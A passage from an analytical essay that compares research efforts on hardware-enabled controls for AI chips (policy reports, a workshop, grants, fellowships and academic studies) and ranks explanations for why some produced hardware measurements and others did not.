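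A weakness of this comparison is that the projects may have differed in difficulty. Timing a GPU takes a GPU and some software. A casing has to survive heat and vibration for months, and the team has to destroy several while testing it. A grant that is generous for the timing project may be too small for the casing project.

The length of the grants is a more convincing explanation. Ning's work on export rules was one part of a doctoral thesis, *Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints*, which also covers disruptions to the chip supply chain and includes a model of how a chip's design affects the time it takes to reach the market. A student who has spent years on the economics of chips already has most of the tools needed to study export controls. SFF's 12 months would hardly be enough for a new student to learn them.

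In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple recommend a publicly backed research programme, perhaps modelled on DARPA. This could provide steadier funding, and universities already know how to hire students on government grants, but it would probably take longer to set up than a philanthropic funding round.

Some projects may have published nothing yet only because the work isn't finished. SFF made its recommendations at the end of 2024. A professor who received the money in spring 2025 and finished the project a year later might submit a paper in summer 2026 and see it published at a conference in 2027. The IBM and Ohio State study appeared online in July 2025 and then in the proceedings of a 2026 conference. On that timetable, the Worcester and Amherst preprint of February 2026 isn't late.

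This is a good defence of the grant recipients but not of the earlier efforts. The CNAS and RAND reports and the August 2024 workshop didn't include experiments that could still be under review. The fellows also published measurements in 2026 despite having less time than the grant recipients. If the flexHEG round has led to no refereed hardware paper by the end of 2027, it will be hard to keep attributing that to a lack of time.

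### The dispute over on-chip controls

Some academics may stay away because they dislike the purpose of the research. A mechanism that lets a regulator disable a chip could also serve an oppressive government or help a large company shut out its rivals. Ansari discusses both dangers and says that better engineering can't remove them. He thinks many countries would refuse to let a foreign power switch off their chips, and even the flexHEG paper concedes that automatic enforcement could look like a violation of sovereignty.

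Chipmakers' opposition to a subject could also lead academics to avoid it, even if no one asks them to. Those who study GPUs depend on the manufacturer for documentation and security fixes, and their students may hope to work there.

All this is untested conjecture. To test it, someone would have to ask hardware-security academics why they turned down a workshop or ignored a grant call, and compare their answers with those of people who took part. Ansari's paper can't settle it either, because he doesn't examine who would support or oppose each mechanism.

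The public record gives some reason to doubt that politics kept researchers away. Six academics signed a paper that argued for government oversight of large-scale AI computing, and two of them later mentioned oversight mechanisms in the plan for a seminar in their own field. Ning and Wentzlaff chose to study export controls, which are at least as contentious. But studying the effects of a rule is different from building the device that enforces it, and researchers who stayed away for political reasons wouldn't appear in the public record.

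### How well the explanations separate the efforts

A good explanation should show why some efforts led to hardware results and others didn't, so the table compares their tasks, expertise and means of testing.

| Effort | Task | Hardware-security specialists among the authors | Means of testing | Hardware result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS and RAND reports | Advise policymakers | None identified | None | No |
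| August 2024 workshop | Explore mechanisms and open questions | Six of ten | None provided | No |
| Worcester and Amherst, probably with SFF's money | Prototype, design or critique | Yes | Two GPUs | Yes |
| University of Southern California and Earendil | Prototype, design or critique | Unknown | Unknown | None identified |
| Fellowships | Run an experiment | Few | Shared or rented GPUs | Yes |
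| IBM and Ohio State | Their own question | Yes | GPU server | Yes |
| Ning and Wentzlaff | Their own question | No, computer architects | Models of chips | Yes |

The assigned task best distinguishes the efforts that produced policy papers from those that produced measurements. None of the efforts that set out to write advice or questions produced a measurement, and everyone known to have set out to test something did. Access to equipment is the second most important factor. It follows almost the same pattern, so the two are hard to tell apart, but it also explains why researchers measured power and timing more often than they built casings.

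The argument that it is too early ranks third. It explains the lack of refereed papers from the grants well, but it explains nothing that happened before them. Funding ranks fourth because short grants are a plausible obstacle for universities, but the amounts don't correlate with the results. Lack of expertise is the most common complaint, but it ranks fifth because the group with the most specialists wrote an agenda, while groups with few specialists ran experiments. The conflict between retrofits and novelty ranks sixth because there is no record of what conferences rejected. The political dispute ranks last because it has a similar lack of evidence, though a few candid interviews could move it up.

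The best evidence that the task and the equipment shaped the output comes from people who took part in more than one effort, because their expertise can't have changed as much as their output did. Kulp co-wrote the RAND report, the workshop's agenda and a working paper on verifying agreements, none of which contains new measurements. Once he had a laboratory, he co-wrote a paper with hundreds of new measurements. Baker went from the same working paper to experiments on power meters. Holcomb attended the August 2024 workshop and later helped test GPUs at Worcester and Amherst.

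Three people are a very small sample, and they weren't assigned to their tasks at random. They may have looked for equipment because they had already decided to do experiments. Immler's case points the other way, since he had relevant experience and probably a grant, but no new hardware paper from his group has turned up. The efforts also share authors and funders, so the table's seven rows are not fully independent evidence, and one unpublished prototype from Earendil or California would change the pattern. The evidence justifies asking the next workshop for an experiment and lending it a GPU, but it doesn't show that a different request would have turned the earlier reports into hardware research.
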